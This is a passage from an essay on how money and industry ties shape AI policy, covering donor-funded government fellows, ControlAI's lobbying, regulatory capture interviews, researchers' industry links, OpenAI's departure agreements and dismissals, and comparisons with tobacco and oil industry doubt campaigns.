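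Many older safety organisations depend on a few rich donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work temporarily in government. Fellows were working on AI in congressional offices and federal departments, some of them close to the drafting of bills. Critics told Politico that this gave one donor's worries about catastrophe too much weight. Horizon replied that it didn't direct its fellows' work and that its funders didn't choose them.

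A fellow is a nearly pure example of the free labour that Hall and Deardorff describe, even if the fellow never promotes a particular bill. Companies can also provide free labour by lending experts to a committee or paying for a fellowship. In both cases, the questions to ask are who pays, who chooses the person, and whether the legislator and the public know.

ControlAI, a British advocacy group, works mainly by meeting with parliamentarians. In an early account of its work, the group said it had met about 60 British parliamentarians and that 20 had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The Guardian reported that the number of supporters had passed 100 by December 2025, and named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the group's backers.

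One signature for every three meetings is a high rate, and it suggests that some legislators will take a public position after a short briefing. But the politicians who accept a meeting are probably more interested in AI than those who ignore the email, and some may have agreed with the statement beforehand. ControlAI could have measured the effect of its briefings by approaching the parliamentarians in random order. A politician also risks little by signing. The campaign hadn't changed the law by the end of 2025, when the British government still hadn't introduced the frontier AI legislation it had promised in 2024.

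Advocates have had more success in shaping the text of a bill when they helped to draft it, as with SB 53 in California. They have sometimes influenced legislative text more than their budgets would predict. So did Mistral, which was a small company when it helped to turn three governments against the EU's draft AI Act.

### What insiders say about capture

Money can influence a law indirectly, by changing what experts think or which experts officials hear from. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture of AI policy would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024).

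The experts worried mostly that regulation would be absent, weak, or too focused on some goals at the expense of others. The channel of influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials consider. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence what researchers study and conclude, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned officials deferring to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the press.

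These are counts of opinions, so they can't show how often capture happens or which channel does the most damage. The seventeen interviewees work on the same subject in the same country, so they may also be repeating the same few stories. The interviews are more useful as a list of channels to investigate. Lobbying reports cover only part of the second channel on that list, and no public register covers the others.

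### How influence reaches researchers

Companies employ many of the people whom governments would consult. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, *Science*, 2023) reports that the share of new American PhDs in AI who took jobs in industry rose from about a fifth in the early 2000s to nearly 70% by 2020.

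Researchers who stay at universities often have ties to the companies too. Casper and colleagues cite *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the careers of computer science professors at leading universities. A large majority of those whose history they could trace had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. The Abdallas asked readers to imagine a health policy conference about smoking at which tobacco companies had funded the event and many of the speakers.

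Ties to industry do not necessarily bias a researcher. A researcher may take a company's grant because nobody else will pay for the computers, and then publish the results, whatever they are. The surveys are somewhat reassuring, since University College London found company and academic researchers about equally likely to support a costly rule on permission for training data. But if nearly everyone has ties to the industry, comparing academics with company staff will miss any influence that has affected both.

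The most likely effect of industry influence is on which questions researchers study. Casper and colleagues describe an analysis by Abeba Birhane and others of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers overwhelmingly appealed to values related to performance, and seldom to users' rights or ethical principles. Company money can't be the whole cause, because engineers like building things that work regardless of who pays them. Whatever the cause, a legislator will find thousands of papers on making models more capable and few on whether an audit would catch a dangerous model.

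Undisclosed industry ties can also mislead legislators about how independent experts are. Five people who wrote the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy held positions that went unmentioned. They included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI companies. A legislator who counted them as independent academics would have given their agreement too much weight, even if all five were sincere.

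Outside researchers also need the companies' permission to do much of their work. A developer decides who gets access to an unreleased model, and its terms of service may let it suspend the account of someone who tries to make a released model misbehave. In March 2024 more than 350 people, many of them researchers, signed a letter asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety testing. Researchers who depend on access have a reason to be tactful about the company that grants it. Companies have a fair reason not to give every applicant access, since a model might help someone make a weapon. The EU's AI Office can request access to models, and if a regulator could also grant access to researchers, they would have less reason to be tactful about the companies.

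### Limits on speaking, and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees of AI companies know more about them than outsiders do, but contracts can stop them from speaking publicly. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements. The next month 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

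On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

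The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

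Parts of both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rule allowed, and how OpenAI had treated people who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety, and none of this is public. If OpenAI had only warned those people, the researchers' account would be much more plausible.

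Whoever is right, careful colleagues will talk to evaluators less if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired. The law offers them little help. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but that list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

The case also bears on researcher buy-in, because these specialists had chosen safety work at a frontier company and their dispute was with their employer. Companies as well as hostile campaigners can discourage such researchers, though people who worry about losing their support usually blame the campaigners.

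### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The best-documented case of an industry interfering with expert agreement began in the early 1950s, when studies linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies hired a public relations firm and in January 1954 published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to support independent research, and they set up a committee to pay for it.

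Much of that research was real science by respectable people. The committee favoured studies of other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity, which let the companies maintain that the question was still open without having to convince anyone that smoking was safe. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the method.

Oil companies later did something similar. Exxon's own scientists began projecting global warming in the 1970s, and Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that most of those projections had been accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to make ordinary citizens and journalists more aware of uncertainties in climate science. By then, researchers largely agreed that people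 were causing recent warming. Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that rejected that view.

Casper and colleagues think some arguments about AI policy resemble earlier ones about tobacco and climate change. They print three statements side by side and ask readers to guess who made them. One comes from a doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and one from the 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed SB 1047. All three call for better evidence before the government acts.

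The resemblance is a good reason to check who funds a call for more research, but it can't show that the call is dishonest, because a person with sincere doubts would use the same words. We know the cigarette companies' doubts were insincere because their internal papers contradicted their public statements.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the state of expert opinion. By the mid-1960s doctors had death records from hundreds of thousands of smokers, so the tobacco companies were attacking an agreement that already existed. AI researchers have no such record for catastrophes that haven't happened. Even in anonymous surveys, where no company could reward an answer, they split over how fast AI should progress and how likely disaster is. Lobbyists didn't create that disagreement, though they can exaggerate it or quote only one side of it.

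AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies. No tobacco executive of the 1950s warned that cigarettes might kill his customers and asked for regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of safety law. Some people therefore suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger, rather than playing it down, to make their products sound powerful or to burden smaller rivals. A company could do both in different statements, exaggerating distant dangers while playing down the faults of a product it sells now.

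The parallel with tobacco is closest on information that only the companies hold. If a developer's tests showed that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, and the developer told legislators that there was no evidence of such a risk, it would be doing what the tobacco companies did. Outsiders proved the case against tobacco only after leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s released millions of pages of internal documents. Laws that require AI developers to keep records of their tests and show them to a regulator could expose the same kind of contradiction decades sooner.
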